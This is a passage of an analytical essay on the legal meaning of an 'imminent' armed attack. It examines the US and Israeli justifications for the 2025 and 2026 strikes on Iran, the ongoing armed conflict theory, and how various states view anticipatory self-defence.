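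Britain's support was cautious. Foreign secretary Dominic Raab said the United States had a right to defend itself, but the prime minister, Boris Johnson, told Parliament that "the strict issue of legality is not for the UK to determine". In the House of Lords, the defence minister Baroness Goldie referred members to Craft's letter for the American case. She also said the United States was confident Soleimani had come to Baghdad to coordinate imminent attacks, which Craft had not claimed. Goldie added that the law required an actual or imminent armed attack, and cited Jeremy Wright's 2017 speech on the meaning of "imminent".

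States including Russia, China, Cuba, Lebanon, Malaysia, Nicaragua, Syria and Venezuela condemned the strike as unlawful, and several of them stressed Iraq's sovereignty. Iraq's parliament voted on 5 January to urge the government to withdraw its request for help from the coalition against Islamic State. When Iran fired missiles at bases in Iraq three days later, Iraq protested that too. Several states that had called the American strike illegal did not comment on the legality of Iran's, and Syria openly supported it.

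These reactions give the American argument limited support. Latvia referred to a "series of dangerous and provocative actions" by Iranian-backed forces, which resembles Craft's wording, but the strike's defenders mostly wrote a sentence or two and did not explain how separate incidents became one armed attack. The reactions offer even less support for a wider view of imminence, because the United States had not relied on imminence in its letter to the Council.

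## What became of imminence in the attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026?

In June 2025 Israel told the UN Security Council that it had attacked Iran to remove an imminent threat. In April 2026, after a second and larger attack, the US State Department's chief lawyer wrote that the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence". He argued that the United States and Israel had been at war with Iran since June 2025 at the latest, and that a state already at war need not show that a new attack is coming. If this ongoing armed conflict theory is right, the definition of "imminent" makes little difference once a war has begun.

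### Israel's "last window of opportunity"

About 200 Israeli aircraft attacked Iran on the night of 12 to 13 June 2025, helped by drones from secret bases inside the country. The targets included nuclear sites and scientists, senior commanders, missile factories and launchers, and airfields, according to the Israeli scholars Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany in Just Security's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War*. The first attack did not damage the enrichment plant deep underground at Fordow, according to Security Council Report (2025). On 22 June the United States bombed Fordow and two other nuclear sites, Natanz and Isfahan. Israel and Iran agreed to a ceasefire the next day.

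Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, explained the attack in a letter that Israel's ambassador sent to the Council (*Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel*; Danon, 2025). Sa'ar called the threat from Iran's nuclear and missile programmes "existential and imminent". He wrote that Iran had sped up secret work on a nuclear weapon and planned to make 10,000 ballistic missiles in three years, and that Israel had also acted to stop imminent attacks by Iran and its allies. He described the operation as "the last window of opportunity to prevent Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons". The Jerusalem Post's *Israel faces immediate threat, Operation Rising Lion was last resort* reports that Gilad Noam, Israel's deputy attorney general, repeated the phrase to the Council.

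The Chatham House and Leiden groups had used the idea of a last window to mean the last chance to stop an attack, whereas Sa'ar meant the last chance to stop Iran from getting a weapon. He did not mention Article 51. His only reference to an "ongoing armed conflict" came in a passage about how carefully Israel was fighting, so it is hard to tell whether he meant it as a reason for the attack.

In the *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i.* (2025), Dorothy Shea justified the American strikes as collective self-defence of Israel, and added that they had advanced "vital United States interests". She never used the word "imminent". She wrote of a "potential nuclear device", and said that it would be "catastrophically dangerous" to assume that Iran would leave one unused. This reasoning puts the burden on Iran to prove that it is harmless, as happened with Saddam Hussein's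 ambiguity in 2003. The claim of collective self-defence also depends on whether Israel itself was entitled to bomb Iran in self-defence.

### How close was Iran to a bomb?

Iran had no nuclear weapon in June 2025, but it had much of the material for several. *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (Dunlap, 2026), a defence of the attacks by a retired American general and military lawyer, cites a New York Times report that Iran held about 970 pounds (440 kilograms) of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. It could have enriched this within days to 90 per cent, the level weapons normally need. In April 2025 Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, had said Iran did not have a weapon but was "months, not years" away. On 12 June the agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations.

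Israel reportedly believed that Iran was making final preparations to test the assembly of a nuclear weapon, but American intelligence judged that Iran had not decided to build one.

All this evidence is about Iran getting a bomb rather than attacking with one. To attack Israel with a nuclear weapon, Iran's leaders would still have had to finish one, find a way to deliver it and decide to use it against a state that could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Sa'ar wrote that Iran had "concrete plans" to eliminate Israel, but he described no plan for a nuclear attack. Iran's position was comparable to a stage somewhere between designing the missiles and storing them in the earlier example of states A and B.

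### Was the 2025 attack lawful?

Within hours of Israel's attack, Marko Milanovic wrote that it was almost certainly illegal. He accepted that a state may act against an imminent attack, but saw no evidence of one. He also thought international law had rejected any right to destroy a weapons programme because an enemy might use the weapon later.

Adil Haque, an American scholar, reached the same conclusion in *Indefensible*, published by Just Security, and added an argument from deterrence. Israel has dozens of nuclear weapons and Iran has none, so an Iranian nuclear attack would be suicidal, and Haque argued that the Iranian government wants above all to survive. He also rejected the threats of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, who had called Israel a "cancerous tumor", as grounds for an attack. If vile statements could justify force, he wrote, humanity would not have survived the Cold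 War. Israel had the burden of proof and published nothing to show that Iran meant to use a bomb it had yet to build, although deterrence can fail and an Israeli government may reasonably not want to rely on it for the country's survival.

Sa'ar's claim about conventional attacks was legally more promising. Iran had fired hundreds of missiles at Israel in April and October 2024, and Israel's ambassador said that Iran was planning another attack on several fronts. Israel did not publish any evidence of such a plan. Such evidence might have justified bombing Iran's launchers as anticipatory self-defence, but it would not easily have justified killing nuclear scientists.

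Nicholas Tsagourias, a professor at Sheffield, defended the attack in *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law* (2025), published on Articles of War, a website for specialist debate run by the Lieber Institute at West Point. He argued that an Iranian attack was imminent on the temporal reading and still more clearly on the contextual one, citing the harm a nuclear weapon would do, Grossi's estimate, the record of attacks by Iran and its allies, and the hostility of its leaders. He also argued that international law is not "a suicide pact" and that the only workable time to defend against a nuclear attack is before it happens.

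Tsagourias's article shows how easily the contextual factors can be used this way. He quotes the Chatham House Principles, under which a government should consider whether its enemy has weapons of mass destruction or "merely" the materials for them. That distinction weakens Israel's case, since Iran had only the materials. He also treats Grossi's "months, not years" as evidence about an attack, but Grossi was estimating how soon Iran could have a weapon. The pattern of earlier attacks makes another missile barrage more likely, but those attacks were conventional and are weak evidence of whether Iran would start a nuclear war.

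Cohen and Shany agreed with Milanovic that preventive self-defence is unlawful, but thought he had chosen the wrong framework because Israel and Iran had probably been in an armed conflict since October 2023. Iranian-backed groups had been attacking Israel since then, Iran had twice attacked it directly, and Iranian leaders kept threatening to do so again. On this view, Israel's attack on 13 June escalated an existing war, so it did not need a new justification under Article 51, though it still had to be necessary and proportionate. They argued that a state in such a war may act to prevent an escalation it expects from its enemy, even if that escalation is not yet imminent.

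Milanovic was not persuaded that occasional missiles from the Houthis of Yemen or Hezbollah made it necessary to bomb nuclear plants and kill Iran's military leaders, even if Iran was responsible for every missile they fired. He also noted that Israel's leaders had described their purpose as stopping a future nuclear threat. This is a serious difficulty, because defensive force has to address the attack that justifies it. Cohen and Shany's account of the timing does not help Israel much either. They mention Iran's weakened air defences and the collapse of Hezbollah's strength, which made an attack easier, and the end of a 60-day deadline for talks, which President Trump had set himself.

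### Rubio's reason for attacking first

The second attack, which the Americans called Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. The United States and Israel carried out nearly 900 strikes in twelve hours, according to Opinio Juris' *The Best Available Self-Defense* (2026), and killed Khamenei and many senior commanders. Earlier that month, Michael Schmitt, an American authority on the law of war, and two co-authors had written that any American strike in the existing circumstances would "(once again) violate" the ban on force. Strauss Center's *Iran Strikes* (2026) quotes the passage. "Once again" implies that they thought the American strikes of 2025 were unlawful too.

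D'Alessandra (2026), in *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force*, sorts the administration's reasons for the war into protecting Iranian protesters, changing the regime and self-defence. Iran's government had killed thousands of protesters in January, but the killing had peaked a month before the attack, and few states accept a right to intervene for that purpose without Security Council authorisation. A war to replace another country's government is plainly unlawful, which left self-defence as the remaining possible legal justification.

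On 2 March Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, said that there had been an imminent threat. He said the United States knew that Israel was going to attack Iran, believed that Iran would "immediately come after us" in response, and was not going to "sit there and absorb a blow". Trump contradicted him within hours, and Rubio later withdrew the suggestion that Israel had determined the timing.

Rubio's was the only American argument that fitted the temporal reading of imminence, because he expected an attack within hours or days. It fails for other reasons. In Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran*, the legal scholar Eliav Lieblich tests it with an example. Isabella threatens to attack Ira, who warns that he will shoot Usa if Isabella attacks. Usa may at least have an argument for disarming Ira first if she has no part in the quarrel, but not if she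 is helping Isabella, because she can then remove the danger by ceasing to help.

The United States had planned the attack with Israel for months and supplied the intelligence used to locate Khamenei. Webster's formula requires a necessity "leaving no choice of means", but the United States had the obvious alternative of pressing Israel to wait, which it could have done as Israel's main weapons supplier.

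Rubio also argued that in "a year or a year and a half" Iran would have so many missiles and drones that nobody could act against it. Dunlap cites this as evidence that the window for action was closing, but on Rubio's estimate it was not closing in February, because it would stay open for another year. Negotiations with Iran were under way, and the Omani mediators had said that the talks would continue the following week. Under the last window test, a state that can wait a year must use that time to look for an alternative to force.

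Other officials also undermined the claim. Shortly before the war, Rubio himself had said that Iran was "not enriching right now". The head of the National Counterterrorism Center resigned on 17 March, writing that Iran had "posed no imminent threat to our nation". D'Alessandra accepts that customary law permits anticipatory self-defence, but found no evidence of an imminent attack in either the temporal or the contextual sense. Middle East Eye reports that Milanovic thought the same of the 2026 strikes.

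### Imminence measured in decades

Ambassador Michael Waltz reported the war to the Security Council in the *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026). He wrote that any analysis of "the imminence, gravity and scope of the threat" had to take account of Iran's "decades of consistently malign foreign and domestic conduct". His examples began with the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran in 1979 and included the bombing of a Marine barracks in Lebanon in 1983 and roadside bombs in Iraq. He did not say that an Iranian attack had been imminent, and he did not repeat Rubio's argument.

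A state's record is relevant to whether it will attack again, and Bethlehem included "a concerted pattern of continuing armed activity" among his factors. But a record that goes back to 1979 would have made an attack equally imminent in 1995, 2010 or 2026, so it cannot explain why the United States had to act on 28 February. It also does not distinguish the probability of an armed attack from that of some hostile act. Domestic repression, which Waltz also counted, has even less to do with how soon Iran would attack another country.

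Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer who helped draft such letters, adds in Just Security that any right of self-defence from the embassy seizure expired no later than 1981, when Iran freed the hostages under the Algiers Accords. The United States did not rely on the seizure when it fought Iran at sea in 1987 and 1988.

Waltz also argued, in a single clause, that the war was "the latest stage in the ongoing international armed conflict" that Shea had described in June 2025. Six weeks later this had become the main American argument.

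### Rubinstein's memorandum

Reed Rubinstein, the State Department's Legal Adviser, published the administration's fullest legal case on 21 April 2026. According to ThePrint, the department posted the memorandum on its website but did not send it to the media, although it sends them most of its statements. Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026) reproduces the full text and notes.

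Rubinstein wrote that the American case did not depend on imminence, but he discussed it for much of two paragraphs, saying that it provided "context". He wrote that any analysis of whether an attack is imminent should consider four things. His note there refers to Bethlehem's 2012 article, but the list in that article differs considerably from his.

| Bethlehem's factor | Nearest equivalent in Rubinstein's list |
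|---|---|
| Nature and immediacy of the threat | The danger of ballistic missiles; nothing on immediacy |
| Probability of an attack | None |
| Continuing pattern of armed activity | The conduct of the state concerned |
| Likely scale of the attack | The destructive power of nuclear weapons |
| Other chances to act in self-defence with less harm to bystanders | Other opportunities to "mitigate the threat" |

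Rubinstein left out the two factors that most directly concern whether and when an attack is coming. He also took a list that Bethlehem had written for armed groups and applied it to a state without explaining why. The memorandum thus gives an official American answer to a question open since 2016.

In a note to the factual part of the memorandum, Rubinstein went further and argued that no state should have to wait until an avowed enemy has a nuclear missile "ready to launch". He concluded that the last effective opportunity to defend civilians against Iran "or other rogue regime" would come "before it obtains a nuclear weapon and the ability to attack with it".

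Rubinstein's conclusion does not follow from his argument. A finished weapon in a depot, with evidence that its owner plans to use it, falls between a missile on the launch pad and a country without a bomb. Under the contextual reading, a state may act at that stage if it will have no later chance. Rubinstein skipped this case and placed the last chance before the weapon exists, when nobody can have planned a particular attack with it. That is preventive self-defence, although he did not use the term. It comes close to the Bush administration's aim in 2002 of stopping rogue states "before they are able to threaten or use" such weapons. It also contradicts the American position on the Osirak reactor in 1981, that a state's military capacity does not by itself justify force.

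The note responds to a real problem, since once a government has built a few nuclear weapons and hidden them on mobile launchers, an enemy may never be sure of destroying them all. But states have faced this danger since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, and have relied on deterrence and inspection. If the mere prospect of a weapon were enough to justify an attack, any state could call another a rogue and attack it while it was still defenceless.

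### The ongoing armed conflict theory

Since Rubinstein disclaimed imminence, his legal case depends on a chain of four claims:

1. Iran, directly or through armed groups, attacked the United States and Israel, and so gave them a right of self-defence.
2. They exercised that right lawfully, and by June 2025 at the latest were in an armed conflict with Iran.
3. The conflict had not ended by 28 February 2026.
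4. While a conflict continues, a state need not show again that an attack is imminent, or that its use of force is necessary and proportionate.

The theory's core is sound, because imminence matters only when no armed attack is under way. Russia's invasion of Ukraine is an armed attack that has not stopped, so Ukraine does not have to prove before each strike on a Russian airfield that the bombers there are about to take off. But Rubinstein applied the same reasoning to a period when, as he acknowledged, the parties had been observing a ceasefire.

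Rubinstein relied mainly on Brian Egan's 2016 statement that a state need not reassess imminence before each new strike on "a particular armed group" that it is already lawfully fighting. The full text, in Lawfare's *State Department Legal Adviser Brian Egan's Speech at ASIL*, shows that Egan was discussing the war against Islamic State. Rubinstein wrote that the principle "applies equally" when the opponent is a state, but cited nothing to support this.

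The extension needs justification because states and armed groups differ in relevant ways. Islamic State had no right under the Charter to be free from attack and no intention of making peace, whereas Iran is a UN member that can negotiate a ceasefire and keep it. When two states stop fighting, Article 2(4) protects each from the other, and an attack after months of quiet looks like a new use of force.

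Egan had spoken only of imminence, but Rubinstein used Egan's sentence to dispense with necessity and proportionality as well, as Finucane points out in Just Security. The Obama administration said in its December 2016 report that both requirements still limit self-defence during an armed conflict when force could affect the rights of other states. Rubinstein also argued that, even if both requirements applied, the attack would satisfy them because of the scale of the Iranian threat. He would then have to show that peaceful means had failed, and the mediators' account of the February talks suggests they had not.

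### Does being at war give a right to attack?

Finucane's central objection is that Rubinstein confused the *jus in bello*, the rules on how to fight, with the *jus ad bellum*, the rules on when states may use force. The rules on how to fight apply whenever an armed conflict exists. Because they protect prisoners and civilians, lawyers define armed conflict broadly. They say that the capture of a single soldier may be enough to start one and that it continues through long lulls. Rubinstein took his test for the end of a conflict from the International Committee of the Red Cross, which asks whether one can "reasonably" rule out renewed fighting. The Red Cross uses this test to decide how long people stay protected, and deliberately avoids judging who had the right to use force.

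Haque had made the same point about Israel in 2025. If an existing armed conflict itself gave permission to attack, both sides would have that permission, and Iran could lawfully have bombed Israel on 11 June. Finucane gives the example of Ukraine, which was in an armed conflict with Russia from 2014, though nobody thinks this made the 2022 invasion lawful. Israel had tried a similar argument over Osirak, citing a continuing state of war with Iraq.

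A defender of the theory can avoid Haque's result by saying that only the original victim keeps the right to attack. Rubinstein seems to mean this, since he stresses that Iran was the aggressor. But that right would then depend on who attacked first and whether that attack is still going on. These are the ordinary questions of self-defence, and the existence of an armed conflict would make no difference.

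The memorandum is weak on both. It dates the conflicts from "at least" various points without settling on one. Iran's missile attacks on Israel in 2024 followed Israeli attacks on Iranian officers in Damascus and on the leaders of Hamas and Hezbollah. Haque calls Iran's attacks unlawful reprisals, but the earlier Israeli attacks make it harder to present Israel simply as the victim. Cohen and Shany note that some writers date the conflict from 2018, when Israel first attacked Revolutionary Guard targets in Syria, which would mean that Israel struck first.

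The American claim has stronger factual support. Rubinstein counted well over 100 attacks on American personnel and bases in Iraq and Syria between 2021 and 2024 by the Revolutionary Guards and groups they supported. Many of these were real attacks, but Iran is responsible for them only if it was substantially involved, since under *Nicaragua* supplying weapons is not enough. But the memorandum cites no attack by Iran on either country after June 2025.

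### The June 2025 ceasefire

Rubinstein argued that the ceasefire only suspended the war to allow negotiations. He wrote that all sides kept planning for more fighting and none declared that hostilities were over.

The last statement is hard to reconcile with what American officials had said. In June 2025 Trump announced the "Official END" of what he called the 12 Day War. His defence secretary spoke of "a cease-fire agreement and the end of the 12-day war", and in October the State Department listed Israel and Iran among eight wars it said Trump had ended. Although these were political boasts rather than legal declarations, Rubinstein's own test depends on what the parties intended and did. They had said the war was over and had largely stopped fighting for eight months.

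The theory also creates a problem under American law. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to end hostilities within about 60 days unless Congress authorises them. Rubinstein published his memorandum days before the 1 May deadline, according to Algemeiner's *US Legal Adviser Says Iran War Justified by Tehran’s ‘Aggression’ Over Decades* (2026). Finucane observes that if the war had continued since June 2025, the deadline had passed long before.

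Cohen and Shany, who had given the theory its most careful defence in 2025, doubted that it covered the second attack. In Just Security in 2026, they wrote that Israel seemed to be arguing that Iran's earlier attack was still going on, and that Iran's efforts to rebuild in places Israel could not bomb had opened another "last window of opportunity". They thought this was the best available argument, but it did not appear to account for the ceasefire with Iran or the agreement that Israel and Hamas reached in October 2025, after which the fighting had ended or fallen sharply on every front. By all accounts, the June bombing had also set back Iran's nuclear programme, so the nuclear threat was less imminent than before.

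### What its defenders reply

Geoffrey Corn and Orde Kittrie, two American law professors, defend the theory in JINSA's *You Bet This Is A War of Choice. Just Not America's*. They argue that the intensity of a war varies and that Iran attacks when it sees an opportunity and then waits, so it would be illogical to make the United States hold back each time until just before the next assault. They also cite more recent incidents than Rubinstein did. On 3 February 2026, forces from an American aircraft carrier shot down an Iranian drone that had "aggressively approached", and hours later Iranian gunboats threatened to seize an American tanker.

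Corn and Kittrie are right that an aggressor should not gain legal protection from every pause. A week's break between barrages does not end an attack. But the two incidents of 3 February were threats, and neither would normally count as an armed attack. Corn and Kittrie also say that the right of self-defence lasts until Iran loses the "willingness or capacity" to continue. A government can rarely prove that it has lost the will to fight, and a country of Iran's size will always have some capacity, so under this test the right might last until Iran surrendered.

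Dunlap treats the existing conflict and contextual imminence as separate justifications, each sufficient on its own. For the first, he cites a ruling by the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia that the law of war applies until there is "a general conclusion of peace". The tribunal was deciding how long the *jus in bello* applies, so the ruling does not show that either side may resume the fighting. His argument from imminence has the same weakness as the case for the 2025 attack, and is weaker still because the programme was now in ruins. He answers that inspectors could no longer say for certain where the enriched uranium was. That is a good reason for concern, but it is not evidence that anybody is about to use the uranium.

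Kenneth Watkin, formerly Canada's senior military lawyer, takes a more moderate position in Just Security's *Operation Epic Fury*. He agrees that a ceasefire only pauses a conflict, and thinks lawyers who examine each attack separately miss the long struggle between Iran and its enemies. But he would apply necessity and proportionality throughout a war, and ask whether its aims as a whole are defensive. He finds the American case most vulnerable on these points. Trump had said the 2025 strikes "obliterated" the nuclear threat, so Watkin asks what had changed. He also asks why defence should require regime change or surrender.

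Cohen and Shany also hold that necessity and proportionality continue to apply. Finucane traces the more permissive view to Yoram Dinstein, who wrote that a state fighting a war of self-defence may continue until the enemy is "utterly crushed". Dinstein was discussing a state that had already suffered an armed attack grave enough to justify war. Even on his view, the United States would have to identify such an attack and explain why the resulting war had not ended with the ceasefire.

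### From April to December 2026

Lawyers continued to argue about the memorandum as the fighting stopped and resumed. The reading list in Just Security's *The Iran–Israel–United States Armed Conflict* (2026) includes a warning from more than 100 experts that the American strikes violated the Charter, and a reply by Corn and three other former military lawyers. In August, Opinio Juris' *Never-ending War* (2026) called Rubinstein's justification "perfunctory" and criticised a concept of self-defence "stretched beyond meaning".

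By then the dispute had spread to neutral ships, which the United States had attacked to enforce its blockade of Iran. Finucane and Ingber (2026), in *Blockade and Article 2(4) of the UN Charter*, argue that these attacks point to violations of the Charter against four countries. The law of naval warfare allows a state at war to enforce a blockade against neutral ships, but it does not settle whether the state was entitled to go to war. The American case therefore again depends on keeping the law of naval warfare separate from the law on when states may use force.

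In late June American forces bombed targets on the Iranian coast after an attack on a commercial vessel, and the two sides then agreed again to halt their attacks (D'Urso 2026, *U.S. and Iran Agree to Halt Attacks after New Round of Airstrikes*). On 10 July Trump said that the ceasefire was over, though he had agreed to more talks (AFP 2026, *Trumps says agreed to more Iran talks but insists truce over*). In August Tabatabai (2026), in *Fighting While Talking*, described a war in which the fighting had become part of the bargaining. On 20 November Finucane and Bridgeman (2026) were still discussing how Congress might end the war, in *What Can Congress Do to Stop the Iran War?*, and Schmitt (2026), in *The Iran War*, judged that the United States was losing despite winning nearly every engagement.

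Under Rubinstein's theory, the United States needed no new justification for any of these renewed rounds of bombing. It could agree to a truce, end it when talks disappointed the president and attack again without showing that Iran was about to attack. Iran, which says it is the victim of the 28 February attack, could use the same theory to justify breaking any truce.

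## Which states accept a wider standard, and which reject it?

The United States and Israel have claimed what amounts to a right of preventive self-defence, though they seldom use the term. Britain and Australia accept contextual imminence. Mexico says that a state may use force only after an armed attack, and the African Union and the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of 120 mostly developing countries, lean towards the same view. Many other governments require an "imminent" attack without defining the term. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran in 2025 and 2026, their allies mostly expressed sympathy or avoided the legal question. No European leader argued that the 2026 war was lawful, according to *War over law* (2026), a commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank.

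### States that want an attack to have begun

The best evidence of a state's legal position is its government's written statement of what the law permits. Few governments have published one on the timing of self-defence. They had a chance to give their views on 24 February 2021, when Mexico, then an elected member of the Security Council, convened an informal meeting on Article 51. The United Nations' *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Permanent Representative of Mexico* (2021) records that 33 other states took part. But the meeting was about force against armed groups in other countries, and each speaker had three minutes. Speakers spent most of the debate on whether the host state must consent, and much less on how imminent an attack must be.

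Mexico has taken the clearest position against any early use of force. In its legal paper in the United Nations' *Identical letters dated 10 January 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i.* (2025), it lists a "prior armed attack" among the conditions of self-defence and calls pre-emptive self-defence "clearly illegal". Mexico argues that the words "if an armed attack occurs" in Article 51 rule out pre-emptive self-defence, and that the article's purpose is to keep unilateral force to a minimum.

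In a footnote, Mexico adds that the Non-Aligned Movement has consistently denied that anticipatory self-defence can be lawful, but it cites an American textbook rather than one of the Movement's own documents. The Non-Aligned Movement (2024) was less explicit at its January 2024 summit, where leaders declared that Article 51 "is restrictive and should not be re-written or re-interpreted" and condemned "the doctrine of pre-emptive attack". This plainly rejects preventive force, but it may not reject force against an attack that is about to begin, because the leaders appealed to the law as stated by the International Court of Justice, which has declined to rule on that question. The declaration is also an unreliable guide to the views of individual members. India, one of the 120 members, defended pre-emptive strikes on armed groups in 2021.

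In its January 2024 common position on cyber operations, the African Union called the right to act against imminent threats "a controversial question" that needed further study. It stressed the words "if an armed attack occurs" and said that international peace favoured a restrictive reading, but it presented this as a policy preference and did not quite say that the law requires it. The text appears in *Common position of the African Union* (2024), published by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia.

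It is hard to say whether Latin America as a region accepts or rejects a wider standard. In 2018 the 33 members of the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States expressed concern about the growing number of Article 51 letters, but the statement that Mexico quotes does not address when a state may act in self-defence.

Japan's National Security Strategy of December 2022 also rules out striking before an armed attack has occurred. But Japanese governments have long held that an attack occurs once the enemy starts to carry it out, even if no missile has landed. In the earlier example, this would probably let state A strike while B's crews were fuelling missiles for a launch against A.

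### States that require an "imminent" attack

France has stated the temporal reading most precisely. In a 2019 paper on cyber operations, its armed forces ministry accepted the use of force against a serious attack that was imminent and certain, but rejected preventive self-defence. Requiring certainty leaves little room for acting on estimates of what an enemy might do, though the ministry was writing only about cyberattacks.

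Most governments that use the word "imminent" do not explain it. According to Adil Haque in Just Security, Estonia and the Netherlands accepted force against armed groups at the 2021 meeting only in response to an actual or imminent attack. In 2026 Norway's foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, said that preventive strikes were unlawful unless an attack was "imminent", according to the online foreign-policy magazine Responsible Statecraft. These statements exclude preventive force but fit either the temporal or the contextual reading.

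The Netherlands added that a state has some discretion in judging whether an attack has ended or only paused. This would help a government justify a strike between two barrages, but would help much less after eight months of ceasefire, as before the 2026 attack on Iran.

India's position is harder to follow. Naidu (2021), in *Upholding the collective security system of the UN Charter*, said for India that a state may defend itself when the situation is "imminent" and demands immediate action. He set three conditions for striking an armed group abroad: the group has attacked repeatedly, the host state is unwilling to deal with it, and the host is actively supporting the attack. He restated this as a need to strike pre-emptively when such a group is about to attack, but none of the three conditions requires an attack to be imminent. Burra (2021), in *India's Decisive Turn on the Right of Self-Defence*,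 considers India's position arguably wider than that of other states. If India requires all three conditions, as Haque thinks likely, its position is narrower in one respect, because it would not allow strikes in a state that was merely too weak to stop the group.

China and Russia have said less about timing. In 2021 China objected to states using force in the name of "preventive self-defence", but this does not show whether it would accept force against an attack that is about to begin. Russia focused on the host state, saying that a victim state must seek the cooperation of a government that is fighting terrorists on its own soil, even if the two have bad relations.

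### The wider standards

Britain and Australia adopted contextual imminence in the Wright and Brandis speeches of 2017. The United States had done so in 2016, but its later statements are looser. At the 2021 meeting it mentioned necessity and proportionality but not imminence, and a day later it bombed militia sites in Syria. Haque finds the American position extreme even among states that accept a broad right of self-defence, because the United States claims it may use force after an attack is clearly over if it expects more. The United States also treats any unlawful use of force as an armed attack, which makes it easier to find a past attack to rely on. In his April 2026 memorandum, Rubinstein went further and argued for acting before a "rogue regime" has a nuclear weapon.

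Israel calls the threats it acts against imminent, but in 2025 its stated aim was to stop Iran from acquiring a weapon. On 28 February 2026, its ambassador, Danny Danon, told the Security Council that Israel had acted to keep the threat from becoming "irreversible" and that diplomacy "has been exhausted" (L'Orient Today, *At the UN, Tehran condemns strikes on Iran*, 2026). Both points concern whether force was necessary rather than how soon an attack would come.

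| Standard | State or group | Document | How certain the placing is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force only after an attack begins | Mexico | Position paper, January 2025 | Clear |
| | Japan | National Security Strategy, December 2022 | Clear, though Japan counts an attack as begun early |
| | Non-Aligned Movement | Summit document, January 2024 | Doubtful: silent on imminent attacks, and members differ |
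| | African Union | Common position, January 2024 | Doubtful: wants further study |
| | Pakistan | Statement, February 2021 | Doubtful: rejected preventive force, unclear on imminent attacks |
| Force against an attack close in time | France | Armed forces ministry paper, 2019 | Fairly clear, but only about cyberattacks |
| | Estonia, Netherlands | Statements, February 2021 | Doubtful: "imminent" undefined |
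| | Norway | Foreign minister's remarks, 2026 | Doubtful: "imminent" undefined |
| | India | Statement, February 2021 | Doubtful: also relies on past attacks |
| | Turkey | Letter, July 2015; statement, February 2021 | Doubtful: refers to threats as well as attacks |
| Contextual imminence | Britain | Wright speech, January 2017 | Clear |
| | Australia | Brandis speech, April 2017 | Clear |
| | United States | White House report, December 2016 | Clear at the time |
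| Preventive force | United States | Security strategies, 2002 and 2006; memorandum, April 2026 | Clear in 2002; doubtful in 2026, when the claim was in a note |
| | Israel | Letter, June 2025 | Doubtful: claims imminence, but aims to stop a weapon |
| Rejects preventive force, otherwise unclear | China | Statement, February 2021 | Doubtful: discussed only armed groups |
| Unclear | Russia | Statement, February 2021 | Discussed mainly the host state |

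Several governments have departed from their own stated positions. The International Law Association listed Turkey among the states that opposed extending the time frame for self-defence, yet Turkey claimed an imminent attack in its 2015 letter on Syria. Russia called the 2026 attack on Iran aggression, but it had claimed self-defence for its own invasion of Ukraine. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said of the 2026 war that international law "isn't the only framework you can apply", although the Netherlands had said at the 2021 meeting that force required an actual or imminent attack.

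Australia's Brandis formula requires an enemy committed to an attack. On 28 February 2026, however, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, supported the United States in "acting to prevent Iran from obtaining a nuclear weapon" (quoted in Just Security, *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran*, 2026). He mentioned no planned Iranian attack, but he also did not say that the law allowed the strikes, so his statement does not show that Australia had changed its view of the law.

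### Sympathy, silence and legal agreement

A government may welcome a strike because it fears the target or relies on the attacker, and still think the strike unlawful. Customary international law depends on what states believe the law permits, so political support is evidence of legal agreement only when a government says the law allowed the strike. Silence is even weaker evidence, because a government that says nothing about the law may agree with the attacker, fear its tariffs or have no considered opinion.

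Condemnation is limited evidence too, because it counts against preventive force but does not show which narrower rule a state supports. A government that calls a strike illegal may believe that all first strikes are illegal, or only that no attack was imminent this time. Norway condemned the 2026 strike while accepting that a state may act against an imminent attack.

### Reactions to the 2025 attacks

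Three international organisations condemned Israel's attack of 13 June 2025. Völkerrechtsblog's *Striking Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2025), an open letter from legal scholars, quotes all three. The Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, which has 57 members, called the attack a "flagrant violation" of the UN Charter. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, which includes China and Russia, called it a "gross violation of international law". In the passages quoted, the Non-Aligned Movement called it "unprovoked" and "heinous" but did not say which rule it broke. Adding up their members would exaggerate the opposition, because many states belong to more than one of the organisations and Iran belongs to all three. The chair of the Movement's coordinating bureau issued its statement on the day of the attack, which left 120 governments little time to consider the law.

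European leaders disagreed about the strikes on Iran. President Emmanuel Macron of France said that there was "no legal basis for these strikes", and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said that the American strikes were "outside the realm of international law". Law Times' *France, Norway say US, Israel military strikes on Iran lack legal basis* contrasts them with the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, who praised Israel for "doing the dirty work". Macron also saw "a legitimacy" in neutralising Iran's nuclear sites, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. France still counts as a legal objector because Macron denied that the law allowed the strikes, even though France shared the goal of keeping nuclear weapons from Iran.

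Britain told the Security Council that the United States had acted to "alleviate" the threat from Iran's nuclear programme and that British forces had not taken part. It did not say whether the strikes were lawful.

### Reactions from February 2026

Legal criticism was broader after the second attack began on 28 February 2026. Russia denounced "armed aggression". According to Tian (2026), in *World needs intl law, not law of jungle*, China said that killing Iran's supreme leader violated Iranian sovereignty and trampled on the Charter's principles, and Malaysia criticised the American and Israeli attacks as violations of sovereignty. Støre again said the attack was not in line with international law. Sweden's foreign minister, Maria Malmer Stenergard, found it difficult to see a legal basis for the attack, according to Newswav's *Scandinavian leaders challenge legality of US-Israel strikes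 on Iran*.

Spain rejected the "unilateral military action" and refused to let American forces use its bases for the attack. Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, said the operation was "outside the rules of international law" (VOI, *European Attitudes Divided on US-Israeli Attack on Iran*, 2026). Macron again said the attack was outside international law, but held Iran mainly responsible for the war.

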